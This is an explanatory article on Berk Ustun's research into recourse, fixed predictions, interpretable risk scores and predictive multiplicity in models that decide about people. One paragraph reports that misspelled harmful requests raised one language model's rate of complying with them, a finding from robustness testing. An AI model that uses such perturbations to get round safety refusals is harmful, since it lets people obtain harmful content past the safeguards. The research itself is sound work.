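# Berk Ustun on accountable machine learning and harm to individuals

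## Who is Berk Ustun, and what counts as harm to an individual?

Berk Ustun is a machine learning researcher at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) who studies models that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview and which patients need closer watching. Developers usually judge such models by how often they are right across a whole population. Ustun, who nearly always writes with co-authors, studies how a model affects individuals, especially those it turns down who have no way to change the result.

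Ustun studied operations research and economics at Berkeley, then earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In his thesis, supervised by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, Ustun (2017) developed two methods for learning scoring systems from data. Scoring systems are models that a person can use by adding and subtracting a few small numbers. Ustun then held research posts at Harvard and Google AI. He also co-founded Petal, a company that uses machine learning to widen access to credit in the United States. UCSD's faculty page *Berk Ustun* lists him as an Assistant Professor at the university's Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute.

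Most of Ustun's later work draws on training in operations research, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. Ustun and co-authors find the most accurate points system, or prove that a rejected applicant has no route to approval, by running a solver over a large number of discrete choices until it can certify the answer.

### Models, features and averages

A classification model is a rule that uses recorded facts about a case, called features, to predict which category the case belongs to. A lender's model might use an applicant's income, debts and age to predict whether they will repay a loan. Developers usually fit the rule to past cases with known outcomes instead of writing it by hand, and then apply it to new people.

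To check the result, they compute an average metric, a single number that summarizes the model's performance over many people. The simplest is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Accuracy is useful, but it treats every mistake alike. Two models with the same accuracy can make mistakes about different people, and accuracy doesn't measure whether those people could do anything about the mistakes.

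An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. Rudin and Ustun, in *Optimized Scoring Systems*, give the example of CHADS2, a stroke risk score for patients with an irregular heartbeat, which assigns one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Other models, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees, are too complex to follow in this way, so developers often use a post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after the model is built.

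Two post-hoc feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction, come up throughout Ustun's work. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one of them, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many altered copies of one person's record, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's illustration of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

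A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and measures how much the expected prediction changes as each of the person's features becomes known. The size of each change can depend on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The resulting scores add up to the difference between this person's prediction and the average.

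People can read the rule an interpretable model used to make a decision, whereas LIME and SHAP give them a simplified approximation of the rule. Lundberg and Lee acknowledged this, writing that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Their method, SHAP, is for models too complex to serve as their own explanation.

### Disuse, misuse and autonomy

In spring 2020 Ustun, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, drew these interests together in a talk that the computer science departments at Maryland and Chicago both hosted online. Its title, *Designing for the Last Mile in Machine Learning*, borrows a phrase from telephone and delivery networks, where the last stretch to the customer's door tends to cause the trouble. Ustun (2020) started from the premise that building a model is now routine in many fields and that things go wrong afterwards, either through disuse, when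 nobody adopts a model that could help, or through misuse, when an organisation adopts a model that hurts people.

Ustun addressed disuse by presenting simple risk scores that clinicians readily adopt. His examples were screening for adult ADHD and predicting seizures in intensive care. Major healthcare providers were already using both scores, according to the biography that accompanied the talk. In the half of the talk on misuse, he made the less familiar claim that models in consumer-facing applications may harm individuals "by violating their right to autonomy".

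A model could do the harm Ustun had in mind without being wrong, biased against a group, or secret, which are the faults behind most complaints about automated decisions. An earlier paper, *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018), supports calling this a harm. It cites research in which people subject to algorithmic decisions saw their lack of autonomy as a source of injustice. That research is evidence of how people feel, but it does not establish a right. The talk's use of the word "right" rests on a moral judgement that many readers will share but that no experiment could settle.

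### Recourse

Autonomy is too loose a term for a developer to test a model for it, so Ustun uses recourse instead. *Actionable Recourse in Machine Learning*, which Ustun presented at a workshop of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines recourse as a person's ability to get a different decision from a model by changing inputs that they can act on. If a lender refuses someone a loan because of a credit score, a person with recourse can change their inputs in a way that guarantees approval. Without recourse, the refusal stands for as long as the lender keeps the model, and the person has no control over a decision that affects their livelihood. Ustun called this loss of control more important than the refusal itself.

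Whether a person has recourse depends partly on which inputs they can change. People can pay down a debt or close a credit card account, but they can't get younger. An applicant can gain a doctorate but can't lose one. Applicants could also change whether they are married, but Ustun and colleagues think no lender should count marriage as a step towards a loan. Rules of this kind are called actionability constraints, and once a developer has written them down, recourse can be defined exactly. A person with features *x* has recourse under a model *f* if *A(x)*, the set of changes open to them, contains at least one change *a* for which *f(x + a)* = 1, where 1 is the outcome they want. Otherwise, the person has a fixed prediction, which means the model will give the same answer whatever they do.

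The definition assumes that the model does not change. An applicant may spend a year clearing debts, only to find that the lender has replaced the model and that recourse under the old one no longer helps.

Ustun and colleagues showed that even a model anyone can read may leave people without recourse, meaning a way to change its decision by changing their own features. They studied linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and listed ordinary choices that can take recourse away. A developer may include a feature that cannot change. A lender may raise the approval threshold, so that steps that were once enough fall short. Recourse may also exist in theory but be unrealistic, as when the only route to approval is to raise an income of $50,000 to $1 million. In one of their constructed cases, the best possible classifier approves only people who have a "yes"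 on every feature, so anyone with a "no" they cannot change can never be approved. Improving accuracy would not help these people, because the model is already as accurate as possible.

Fixed predictions can be useful, for example when they stop spammers from getting past a filter for malicious content by rewording a post. They cause harm when they are unfavourable and shut people out of something they need, which is called preclusion. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) point to a United Kingdom model for allocating donor livers that turned out to exclude all young patients from a transplant, however ill they were. These patients would eventually be old enough to be considered, but someone with a failing liver cannot wait that long.

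### A worked example

*Prediction Without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023), which Ustun co-wrote, gives a small invented example. A lender has records of 150 people, 90 of whom repay their loans and 60 of whom do not. The model uses two yes/no features: whether the person has applied before and whether the person is 60 or over. Both can change from no to yes but not back.

| Applied before | 60 or over | Would repay | Would not repay | Most accurate model | Right | Right if everyone is approved |
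|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve | 25 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve | 25 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve | 25 | 25 |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Reject | 27 | 15 |
| **Total** | | **90** | **60** | | **102** | **90** |

The most accurate model predicts the majority outcome in each row. Most people in the first three rows repay, so it approves everyone in those rows. In the last row, 27 of 42 do not repay, so it rejects all 42. The model is right for 102 of 150 people, or 68%. On accuracy alone, it is better than approving everyone, which is right for 90 people, or 60%.

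The 42 people who have applied before and are 60 or over can't change either fact, and the model rejects anyone with both features. Their predictions are therefore fixed, even though 15 of them would have repaid. The model approves people in the other rows for now, but a 59-year-old who has applied before will lose approval on their next birthday and never get it back.

Approving everyone is the best the lender can do here without precluding anyone. People in the last row cannot move to another row, so any model that rejects that row precludes them. A model without preclusion must therefore approve it, and in the other three rows approval is the accurate answer anyway. This results in 12 fewer correct predictions out of 150 than the more accurate model makes. With only these two features, the lender cannot reduce that loss without precluding someone, because nothing in the data separates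 the 15 people in the last row who would repay from the 27 who would not.

SHAP would not help anyone in this group. Lundberg and Lee's formula, applied to the table, starts from the average approval rate, 0.72. Knowing that a person has applied before lowers the expected rate to 0.47, and knowing that they are also 60 or over lowers it to zero. Taking the features in the opposite order gives almost the same steps, so each feature's average score is about −0.36. This is a fair account of the prediction, but it tells the applicant only that two facts they cannot change counted against them about equally.

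A person's prediction can be fixed even when they can change some of their features. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives a similar example with 160 people and two features, whether a person is 60 or over and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. The most accurate model approves only applicants under 60 who have at least that much saved. It rejects all 70 older applicants however much they save, including the 20 who would repay. This is arguably the crueller case, since these applicants have every reason to think that saving will help.

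A lender might object that 27 of the 42 people in the first example would default, so refusing them is ordinary prudence. It is hard to say that the refusal harmed those 27. Kothari and colleagues give a moral reply, that society has reasons such as equality of opportunity to protect access to loans and jobs even at some cost. They also reply that a lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to. We know that 15 of the rejected group were good risks only because the numbers in the table are made up. A real lender that rejected the whole group would never find out, and the people in it could never build the record that would prove the model wrong. Kothari and colleagues connect this to the roughly 26 million "credit invisibles" in the United States, people whose creditworthiness no lender knows.

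The second reply seems stronger, because it does not require the lender to share anyone's view of a fair society. On that basis, Kothari and colleagues suggest that protecting access may cost nothing in practice. Their own example does not support this, since 27 of the 42 extra loans would default. The cost in real lending depends on the data and on whether the lender can find another feature, preferably one that applicants can act on, that separates good risks from bad ones.

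Ustun favours models that people can read, such as risk scores, over explanations that a second method adds afterwards. He and his co-authors have argued that an audit should establish whether each person can change their prediction, a procedure they call recourse verification. US lenders must send rejected applicants an adverse action notice giving the principal reasons for the refusal. Ustun and his co-authors want the notice to also help the applicant get a different answer.

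## Why does Ustun favour models that people can read over explanations added afterwards?

Ustun stated this preference most plainly in a 2018 paper with his thesis supervisor, Rudin. They reported that new methods could build transparent models that were often as accurate as black boxes, meaning models that are too complicated to follow or that a company keeps secret. They wrote that this "calls into question the overall need for black box models" in medicine and criminal justice.

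Ustun's own statements are milder. In the 2020 talk, Ustun described simple risk scores as "readily adopted", which concerns whether doctors will use a model more than whether to trust an explanation of a complex one. Ustun also teaches a UCSD course, DSC 291, on interpretable and explainable machine learning. A student's summary of the fall 2024 class describes 17 papers, beginning with decision trees and other readable models and moving on to LIME and SHAP. The student concluded that people overstate the conflict between interpretability and performance, and that post-hoc explanations rely heavily on approximation. Those conclusions fit the 2018 paper, but a student's summary is weak evidence of what Ustun said in class.

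This record supports a preference for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions if they predict about as well as the alternatives, but not a general rule against using complex models or explaining them.

### The case against black boxes

Rudin and Ustun cite Glen Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record who failed to get parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. Rodriguez could not find out how the tool had produced the score, let alone correct it. With a points system, he or a lawyer could have redone the sum. Rudin and Ustun also point to the seller's incentives, since a company that is allowed to hide its model never has to justify a prediction or take responsibility for a mistake.

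The case for readable models depends largely on whether they can predict well. Rudin and Ustun draw on the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed that for many problems a large number of different models predict almost equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin and Ustun see no inherent reason why such a large group should exclude a model that fits on an index card. That makes a good readable model plausible but doesn't prove that one exists for a particular problem, so somebody has to search for it.

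### How an optimized risk score is learned

Many older risk scores came from a panel of experts, or from a shortcut in which the developer fits an ordinary regression model and rounds its weights to whole numbers. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, treat the choice of features and points as a single optimization problem:

minimize (1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢsᵢ*)) + *C₀* × (number of features used), with every point value a whole number, for example between −5 and 5.

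Here *n* is the number of people in the data and *sᵢ* is person *i*'s total score, including a fixed starting value. *yᵢ* is +1 if the outcome happened to that person and −1 if it did not. The first term, the logistic loss, is large when a confident prediction is wrong. If a patient goes on to have a seizure, the loss is 0.31 if the predicted risk was 73%, but 3.05 if it was just below 5%. Minimizing this loss tends to produce calibrated risks, meaning that about 27% of patients with a predicted risk of 27% have the outcome.

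The second term adds a penalty, *C₀*, for each feature, so the solver keeps a feature only if it lowers the average loss by more than *C₀*. Developers can also cap the number of features or add other rules, such as requiring that a history of seizures never lower a patient's predicted risk.

Limiting the weights to whole numbers makes the best score hard to find. Choosing six inputs out of 87 and giving each a non-zero whole-number weight between −5 and 5 allows about 500 trillion different scores. Rounding fractional weights avoids this search but can make the model useless. When Ustun and Rudin tried it on records of 41,188 telemarketing calls by a bank, every weight rounded to zero, and the model gave all customers the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. Some developers first scale the weights so that the largest is 5, which keeps more inputs but distorts the risks. On data about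 released prisoners, the average gap between predicted and observed risk of rearrest was 24.2 percentage points with this method and 2.4 with the exact method.

The exact solver works by elimination:

1. It splits the possible scores into regions. Within each region it temporarily drops the whole-number rule and replaces the curved loss with a set of flat planes that never rise above it.
2. The solution to this easier problem is a floor, because no whole-number score in the region can have a lower value.
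3. If the floor is no better than the best score found so far, the solver discards the entire region.
4. When it finds a new whole-number score, it computes the true loss there and adds another plane, which tightens the approximation.

Once no remaining region has a floor below the value of the best score found, the solver has proved that score optimal without trying all 500 trillion. Rounding provides no such proof, so if a rounded score performs badly, the developer can't tell whether rounding caused the problem or whether no short score would have worked. If a score proved optimal performs badly on the same data, the cause is the limits on its form, and the developer can decide which to relax.

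The guarantee covers only the records used for training, so the developer must still test the score on new people, although simple models tend to hold up well. The solver also doesn't always finish. Ustun and Rudin ran it for 20 minutes on each of six public datasets, allowing at most five features per score, and it proved optimality on two. On a dataset of spam emails, the gap between the best score it had found and the floor was still 27.8%. Even so, its scores had the best calibration on five of the six datasets.

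Ustun and Rudin also tested a more careful shortcut, which came close to the exact method. They rounded 1,100 regression models, adjusted the points in each, and kept the best, which ranked people as well as the exact method did on two datasets. The exact method has a clearer advantage when users add their own conditions. For a sleep apnoea test at Massachusetts General Hospital, Rudin and Ustun trained 975,000 versions of a standard regression model, and only 1% met the hospital's three requirements.

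### One patient's seizure risk

Rudin, Ustun and doctors at the same hospital built a risk score called 2HELPS2B for intensive care patients whose brain activity is monitored through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They had 5,427 recordings, and a seizure followed within 24 hours in 12.5% of cases. The name is a mnemonic for the score's six items. The last column below shows an invented patient who has had seizures before and whose EEG shows periodic discharges on one side of the brain.

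| Item | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern faster than **2 H**z | 1 | 0 |
| **E**pileptiform discharges | 1 | 0 |
| **L**ateralized periodic discharges, or either of two related patterns | 1 | 1 |
| **P**atterns with fast or sharp activity on top | 1 | 0 |
| Prior **s**eizures | 1 | 1 |
| **B**rief rhythmic discharges | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2** |

The risk is 1/(1 + exp(3 − total)), but doctors can read it from a printed table, which gives 12% for one point, 27% for two, 50% for three and 73% for four. This patient has two points, so the risk is 27%. If brief rhythmic discharges appear an hour later, the total rises to four and the risk to 73%. If instead the doctor doubts the old record of a seizure, they can subtract that point, which lowers the risk to 12%. Ustun and Rudin count this among the benefits of risk scores, because users can see how changing an input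 would affect the prediction and can make an informed decision to overrule it.

In tests on recordings held back from training, 2HELPS2B had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.819. Given one patient who had a seizure and one who did not, it ranks the first higher about 82% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The risks 2HELPS2B predicted were off by 2.7 percentage points on average.

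Clinicians have kept using the score. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (2025) cites several validations in critically ill patients, and *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) extends the score to how patients fare after sedation.

The same method produced the adult ADHD screener, which has six questions, such as how often a person leaves their seat in meetings. A total score of 14 or more out of 24 suggests ADHD. According to *ADHD-related attentional variability and its impact on postural stability in young adults*, a 2026 paper that used the Turkish version, the original screener identified 91.4% of people with the condition and correctly ruled it out in 96% of those without it.

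### What can go wrong with an explanation

LIME and SHAP describe a model from outside. In a 2023 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, Rudin argued that such explanations "have to be wrong", because if they were always right, you could use the explanation instead of the black box.

This argument is persuasive for LIME, which fits a small model to imitate a large one. It is less persuasive for SHAP, whose scores can be exactly right as averages and still be useless as a substitute for the model. A SHAP score describes only how a prediction differs from the average, and it causes trouble when people take it to mean something else. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes evidence that people who rely on SHAP frequently misunderstand it.

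An explanation can also match the model it explains more closely for some people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested four methods that imitate a black box with a simpler model, using real data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and the justice system. The imitations matched the black box significantly better for some protected groups than for others. A developer who checks only the average match could miss this, much as average accuracy can hide who is affected by a model's mistakes.

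Explanations can also differ between equally accurate models. Suppose a lender has two such models, one relying mostly on income and the other on savings. A rejected applicant would get a different reason depending on which model the lender happened to keep, even if both explanations were faithful to their models.

Interpretable models also have this problem, as the seizure work shows. The hospital later asked for a shorter score, and the best four-item version gives two points for lateralized periodic discharges and one for prior seizures. The patient in the table would get three points and a risk of 50%, almost double the 27% from 2HELPS2B. The two scores rank patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.801 and 0.819, and the doctor can't tell from either score which risk to believe. But the doctor can at least see that the scores differ in how much weight they give one EEG pattern, and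 can apply clinical judgement to that. With two black boxes, the doctor would have only the two percentages.

### Does a readable model predict as well?

Rudin and Ustun have good evidence that, for records of ordinary facts about people, readable models often predict as well as more complex ones. They used data on 33,796 released prisoners to predict six kinds of rearrest and compared their scoring systems with eight other methods. All the methods performed almost identically, except for some older decision-tree methods that sometimes did badly. On sleep apnoea data from 1,922 patients, their scoring system had an AUC of 0.770 and a more complex method had 0.759. They also warn that people often try one old decision-tree method, find it inaccurate, and wrongly conclude that the problem needs a black box.

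A readable model can match a black box's accuracy and still make many mistakes if the black box makes many too. One of their scoring systems for rearrest correctly flagged 76.6% of the people whom police arrested again, but it also flagged 44.5% of those who were not rearrested. Someone wrongly flagged could see exactly how the model reached its prediction, which is more than Rodriguez could do, but the prediction would still be wrong.

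In the seizure project, the simpler scores ranked patients less accurately. A regression model with 26 inputs, built without the whole-number rule or the limit on size, reached an AUC of 0.845, against 0.819 for the six-item score and 0.801 for the four-item one. The four-item score therefore ranked about four more pairs of patients in every hundred wrongly than the 26-input model did. The 26-input model was also fairly simple, so these figures don't show how much better a neural network might have done. The more recent clinical studies of 2HELPS2B don't settle this either, since a score can work on new patients even if a more complex model would work better.

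The claim of similar performance also depends on the type of data. In the 2020 lecture slides *The Extremes of Interpretability*, Rudin limits it to tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of past strokes. Images and sound are different, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has since built neural networks that read mammograms by comparing parts of an image with past cases, and Rudin told Quanta Magazine that these networks lost no accuracy against standard benchmarks. However, nobody could work through such a network on an index card, as they could with a risk score, so "interpretable" has a much broader meaning here.

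### Reading a model and understanding it

A short model isn't always easy to follow or use. According to the student's summary of Ustun's course, a larger decision tree may be easier to follow if it uses facts that mean something to the reader. The doctors in the seizure project wanted a new version of 2HELPS2B partly because a single item could require checking several EEG patterns. Ustun and Rudin offered them a five-item score that ranked patients slightly better than the four-item one, but the doctors decided that the gain did not justify the extra checking time.

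Readability also depends on the reader. Neurologists train extensively to recognize the patterns in 2HELPS2B, so a patient's family could add up the points without knowing what most of them meant. A loan applicant would more easily understand a score based on debts and income.

User studies give mixed evidence on whether explanations help people spot a model's faults. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick had people judge social media posts with advice from an unreliable model. Highlighting the features behind the advice did not help them catch its errors. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped people notice when a model was directly biased, but not when the bias worked through a stand-in for a protected trait.

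These results weaken the case for relying on explanations, but they don't show that people make better decisions with a risk score. Testing that would require comparing people who make the same decisions using each kind of model.

### Where Ustun and Rudin differ

Rudin went further than the paper written with Ustun in a later article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that developers should replace such models with interpretable ones. Rudin accepts that interpretable models are harder to train. Rudin told Quanta Magazine that the effort is "not really worth it" for low-stakes uses such as advertising, although ChatGPT had made Rudin think that even some low-stakes systems need to be interpretable.

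Much of Ustun's work since 2018 has been on tools for models that other people have already built. In the 2020 talk, Ustun promised methods to prevent harm "without interfering in model development", which is hard to reconcile with a demand that developers replace their models. The responsiveness scores that Cheon, Friedler and Ustun proposed in 2024 are post-hoc explanations that work on any model, and their paper's subtitle calls them "Model-Agnostic Explanations for Recourse". Ustun has also worked with Ziyang Guo and others on *Explanations Are a Means to an End*. Unlike Rudin's complaint, the one suggested by this title is that researchers produce explanations without settling what they are for.

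Ustun's interest in recourse may account for the difference. Replacing a black box with a readable model would not guarantee a rejected applicant a route to approval. Someone would still have to check whether such a route exists, and they can run that check on a complex model too.

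## What does Ustun want an audit to find that average accuracy hides?

Recourse verification is harder than recommending steps to a rejected applicant. Most earlier tools recommended steps, so they needed to find only one route to approval. To prove that someone has no route, an auditor must rule out every change the person could make. Kothari and colleagues developed a way to do this.

### Listing everything a person could do

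The auditor first writes down the actionability constraints. Some apply to a single input, such as requiring the number of credit cards to be a whole number. Others link inputs. For example, an applicant who waits two years for a longer credit history also gets two years older, and someone without a job can't report working 40 hours a week.

The auditor then builds the reachable set, which contains every combination of inputs the person could attain. Take an invented applicant who is 30 and has three credit cards and three years of credit history. Suppose they can close cards but not open new ones, and the auditor looks up to two years ahead. The number of cards can be three, two, one or zero. Age and credit history must increase together, so they can be 30 and three, 31 and four, or 32 and five. That gives 4 × 3 = 12 combinations, including the applicant's current one.

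Real models use dozens of inputs, so Kothari and colleagues build the set with a solver. It finds the smallest permitted change not yet in the set, adds it, and repeats until it can prove that no others remain. When inputs can change independently, as cards and time do here, the software lists the options for each separately and then combines them, which saves a great deal of computing.

The auditor then runs the model on every combination in the set. If the model approves at least one, the person has recourse. If it rejects them all, the person has no recourse, provided the set is complete. If it rejects them all but the set is incomplete, the auditor abstains, because the model might approve a combination that isn't in the set.

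This procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works on black-box models as well as risk scores. The auditor can also reuse the reachable sets for another model, since the changes people can make don't depend on the model.

Sometimes an auditor can tell, without running the model, that a person has a way to get approved. Suppose the person's reachable set contains 10% of the good borrowers in a dataset, and the model wrongly rejects fewer than 10% of good borrowers overall. The model must then approve at least one combination of features in the set.

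### Why passing the audit does not make a model safe

Kothari and colleagues recommend using only constraints that apply to everyone, such as physical limits and the way a dataset records its facts. Real people face further limits. The applicant above, for example, might need all three cards to get through the month. Further limits can only shrink the reachable set, so if the model rejects all 12 combinations, it also rejects whichever ones remain. A finding that the applicant can gain approval is less reliable, because it may depend on one combination that they can't attain in practice. The audit can therefore show that a model leaves some people no way to gain approval, but it can't certify that a model is safe.

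A finding that an applicant has no way to get approved is only as reliable as the constraints the audit assumes. In the invented example, a lender could fairly object that applicants can open new cards. Kothari and colleagues suggest rerunning the audit with only the constraints that all sides accept. If the model still rejects every change the applicant could make, the finding doesn't depend on the disputed constraints.

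Their method also requires inputs with a limited number of values, so they sorted amounts such as income into bands. Ustun and co-authors later handled continuous inputs in *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) by testing a random sample of the permitted changes. If at least a tenth of those changes worked, there would be less than a 5% chance that 29 random ones all failed. So if all 29 fail, an auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than a tenth of the permitted changes work, but can't be sure that none do.

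### How many rejected applicants have no way back?

Kothari and colleagues trained three types of model on three lending datasets. Logistic regression is a linear model, while XGBoost and random forests each combine many decision trees. For each model, the table gives the share of rejected people who had no recourse.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
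| FICO home-equity loans | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The random forest was the worst model on two datasets and by far the best on the third, so a lender can't predict preclusion from the type of model. Average performance doesn't reveal it either. On the FICO data, the random forest and XGBoost ranked applicants about equally well, with AUCs of about 0.78. A lender choosing between them could reduce preclusion and lose almost no accuracy, but only after measuring preclusion for both models.

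Existing tools for recommending steps toward approval did badly as audits. On the FICO data, one of them, DiCE, recommended impossible changes for 42.1% of the people whom XGBoost rejected. It found nothing for another 42.7%, about half of whom did have recourse. Roughly 15% got a usable recommendation, although 77.7% had some route to approval. Many of the impossible changes were hard to spot, since about 27% of people were told to change five or more inputs at once.

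Ustun's earlier tool, from the 2018 paper on linear models, also failed here. It never missed a person who had recourse, but it proposed impossible steps to 41.1% of those whom logistic regression rejected, because it couldn't handle constraints that link inputs. When the audit enforced only simple constraints on each input, recourse appeared to exist for about 99% of people. An audit therefore misses much of the preclusion in these datasets if it assumes that inputs such as age and credit history can change independently.

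### People who are not in the data

An audit of past applicants can miss future applicants who have no way to change their prediction. Lawless and colleagues therefore check whole regions, such as all men aged 21 to 25, including people who don't appear in any dataset. They call a region confined if nobody in it can change their prediction.

Their method, ReVer, relies on Farkas' lemma, a classical result that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. Here the inequalities describe a person in the region who takes a permitted action and gets approved, so a contradiction proves that no such person exists. ReVer searches for the largest region with a proof of this kind.

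Lawless and colleagues tested ReVer on 155 regions of the FICO data, each grouping people who share traits they can't change. Checking every training record suggested that everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the regions, but ReVer could confirm this for only 54.2%. In the 37.4% it could not confirm, the record-by-record check had overlooked possible applicants with fixed predictions. Some of those applicants may never appear in practice, since ReVer counts any combination of inputs that the constraints allow. ReVer took under five seconds on average, but it handles only linear models.

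ReVer also works without data about people, which helps outside auditors. Lawless and colleagues used it on a published Pennsylvania sentencing score that predicts reoffending from 37 features and rates anyone with fewer than five points as low-risk. They found two groups, defined by age and sex, that could never get that rating. One group was men under 21. The score predicts that they will reoffend whatever their criminal history, according to *Responsiveness Verification*. Nobody had noticed this, although the score was simple enough for experts to read and third parties had audited it periodically.

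This audit uses the term recourse loosely, because it treats past convictions as something people could erase, which nobody can do. It tested whether age and sex alone could determine the result, and for these groups they did.

### Should there always be a way through?

When people have reason to trick a model, as with a spam filter, it is bad if the same audit finds that they can change its predictions. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Ustun and co-authors tested models that detect automated accounts on Twitter. They found that 60% of the most accurate model's predictions could be manipulated. Using only inputs that nobody could change prevented manipulation but reduced the AUC from 0.763 to 0.570, not far above guessing. They audited 901 models and chose from the 76 that passed, which cut manipulable predictions to 9.9% and kept an AUC of 0.727.

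They found a similar weakness in language models that are supposed to refuse harmful requests. OLMo 2 7B complied with 22.7% of such requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 27.7%, so OLMo looked safer. When the requests contained misspellings, OLMo's rate rose to 54.4% while Llama's fell to 25.8%.

Lenders may also worry about manipulation, since closing an unused card might win approval without making the applicant more likely to repay. Recourse verification can't distinguish such a change from one that improves the chance of repayment, because it checks only whether some permitted change would win approval. Kothari and colleagues let the auditor decide which actions to count, and suggest that developers define features that people can act on. Developers must still find features, perhaps existing debt, where the change that wins approval also makes the loan safer.

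Cost is a harder objection. Kothari and colleagues draw on equality of opportunity in their moral case for protecting access, and on the principle that everyone should be able to get basic health insurance. Someone could accept that case for health insurance and still ask why a private lender should bear the cost of bad loans.

They also replied that rejected applicants never get to show they would repay. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) proposes giving people recourse and approving some applicants at random as safeguards against this. Both safeguards let the lender collect the missing repayment records and correct the model, and both worked across a range of simulated conditions.

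Collecting those records still costs money, because some of the new borrowers will default. The lender recovers that loss only if the group defaults less often than the model predicted.

### Predictions that depend on which model the developer picked

A person can also lose out because the developer happened to choose one good model over another. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people in four groups of 25. Four linear models tie for the best possible accuracy, 75%, and each is wrong about a different group. The mistakes are in bold.

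| Group | Actual outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |

The developer can't use accuracy to choose among these models, but the choice determines which 25 people get a wrong prediction. Marx and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity and measure it in two ways. They start with the model the developer would normally use, *h₀*, and the set *S* of all models of the same type whose error rate exceeds that of *h₀* by at most a small amount *ε*.

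- Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one model in *S*: (1/*n*) Σ max over *h* in *S* of 1[*h(xᵢ)* ≠ *h₀(xᵢ)*].
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer switched to a single other model: max over *h* in *S* of (1/*n*) Σ 1[*h(xᵢ)* ≠ *h₀(xᵢ)*].

The term 1[...] equals one when the two predictions differ and zero when they agree. In the table, ambiguity is 100%, because for every group at least one model's prediction differs from that of the model the developer chose. Discrepancy is 50%, because any two models give different predictions for two of the four groups.

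To measure ambiguity in real data, a solver finds, for each person, the most accurate model that would give them the opposite prediction. The person counts toward the ambiguity figure if that model's error rate is within *ε* of the original's. Marx and colleagues did this with linear models they trained themselves on records of people whom COMPAS had scored. Allowing one percentage point more error, they found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. In a related dataset on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

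The 44% is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one nearly equally accurate model. That may be a different model for each person, so a typical alternative could change fewer than 44% of predictions. The best model was also wrong about a third of the time, and Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the error rate plus *ε*, so part of what they measured is how hard it is to predict rearrest. Even so, a person in the 44% who received an unfavourable prediction could point to a nearly equally accurate model that disagrees.

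A developer could break ties between models using a second goal, but more than one model may remain. When Marx and colleagues looked for similar accuracy across racial groups, 102 models were still nearly as good as the best. They don't recommend one solution for every case, but they want developers to report multiplicity as routinely as test error, so that the people affected can argue for a different model, a favourable prediction where models conflict, or no model at all.

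Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun extended both measures to risk estimates in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022). They count a conflict when a person's estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount, which suits medical scores better than a yes-or-no comparison. If a developer withheld every conflicting prediction, ambiguity would equal the share withheld. A separate team, featured in UC San Diego's *When the Stakes Are High, Do Machine Learning Models Make Fair Decisions?*, recommends searching a wider range of models and having people settle the disagreements.

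Errors in the training records also create arbitrary mistakes. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) altered five clinical datasets so that 5% of patients with a condition appeared not to have it. Over half of all patients then had a record that might be wrong, with no way to tell which records were wrong.

### When personal information makes predictions worse

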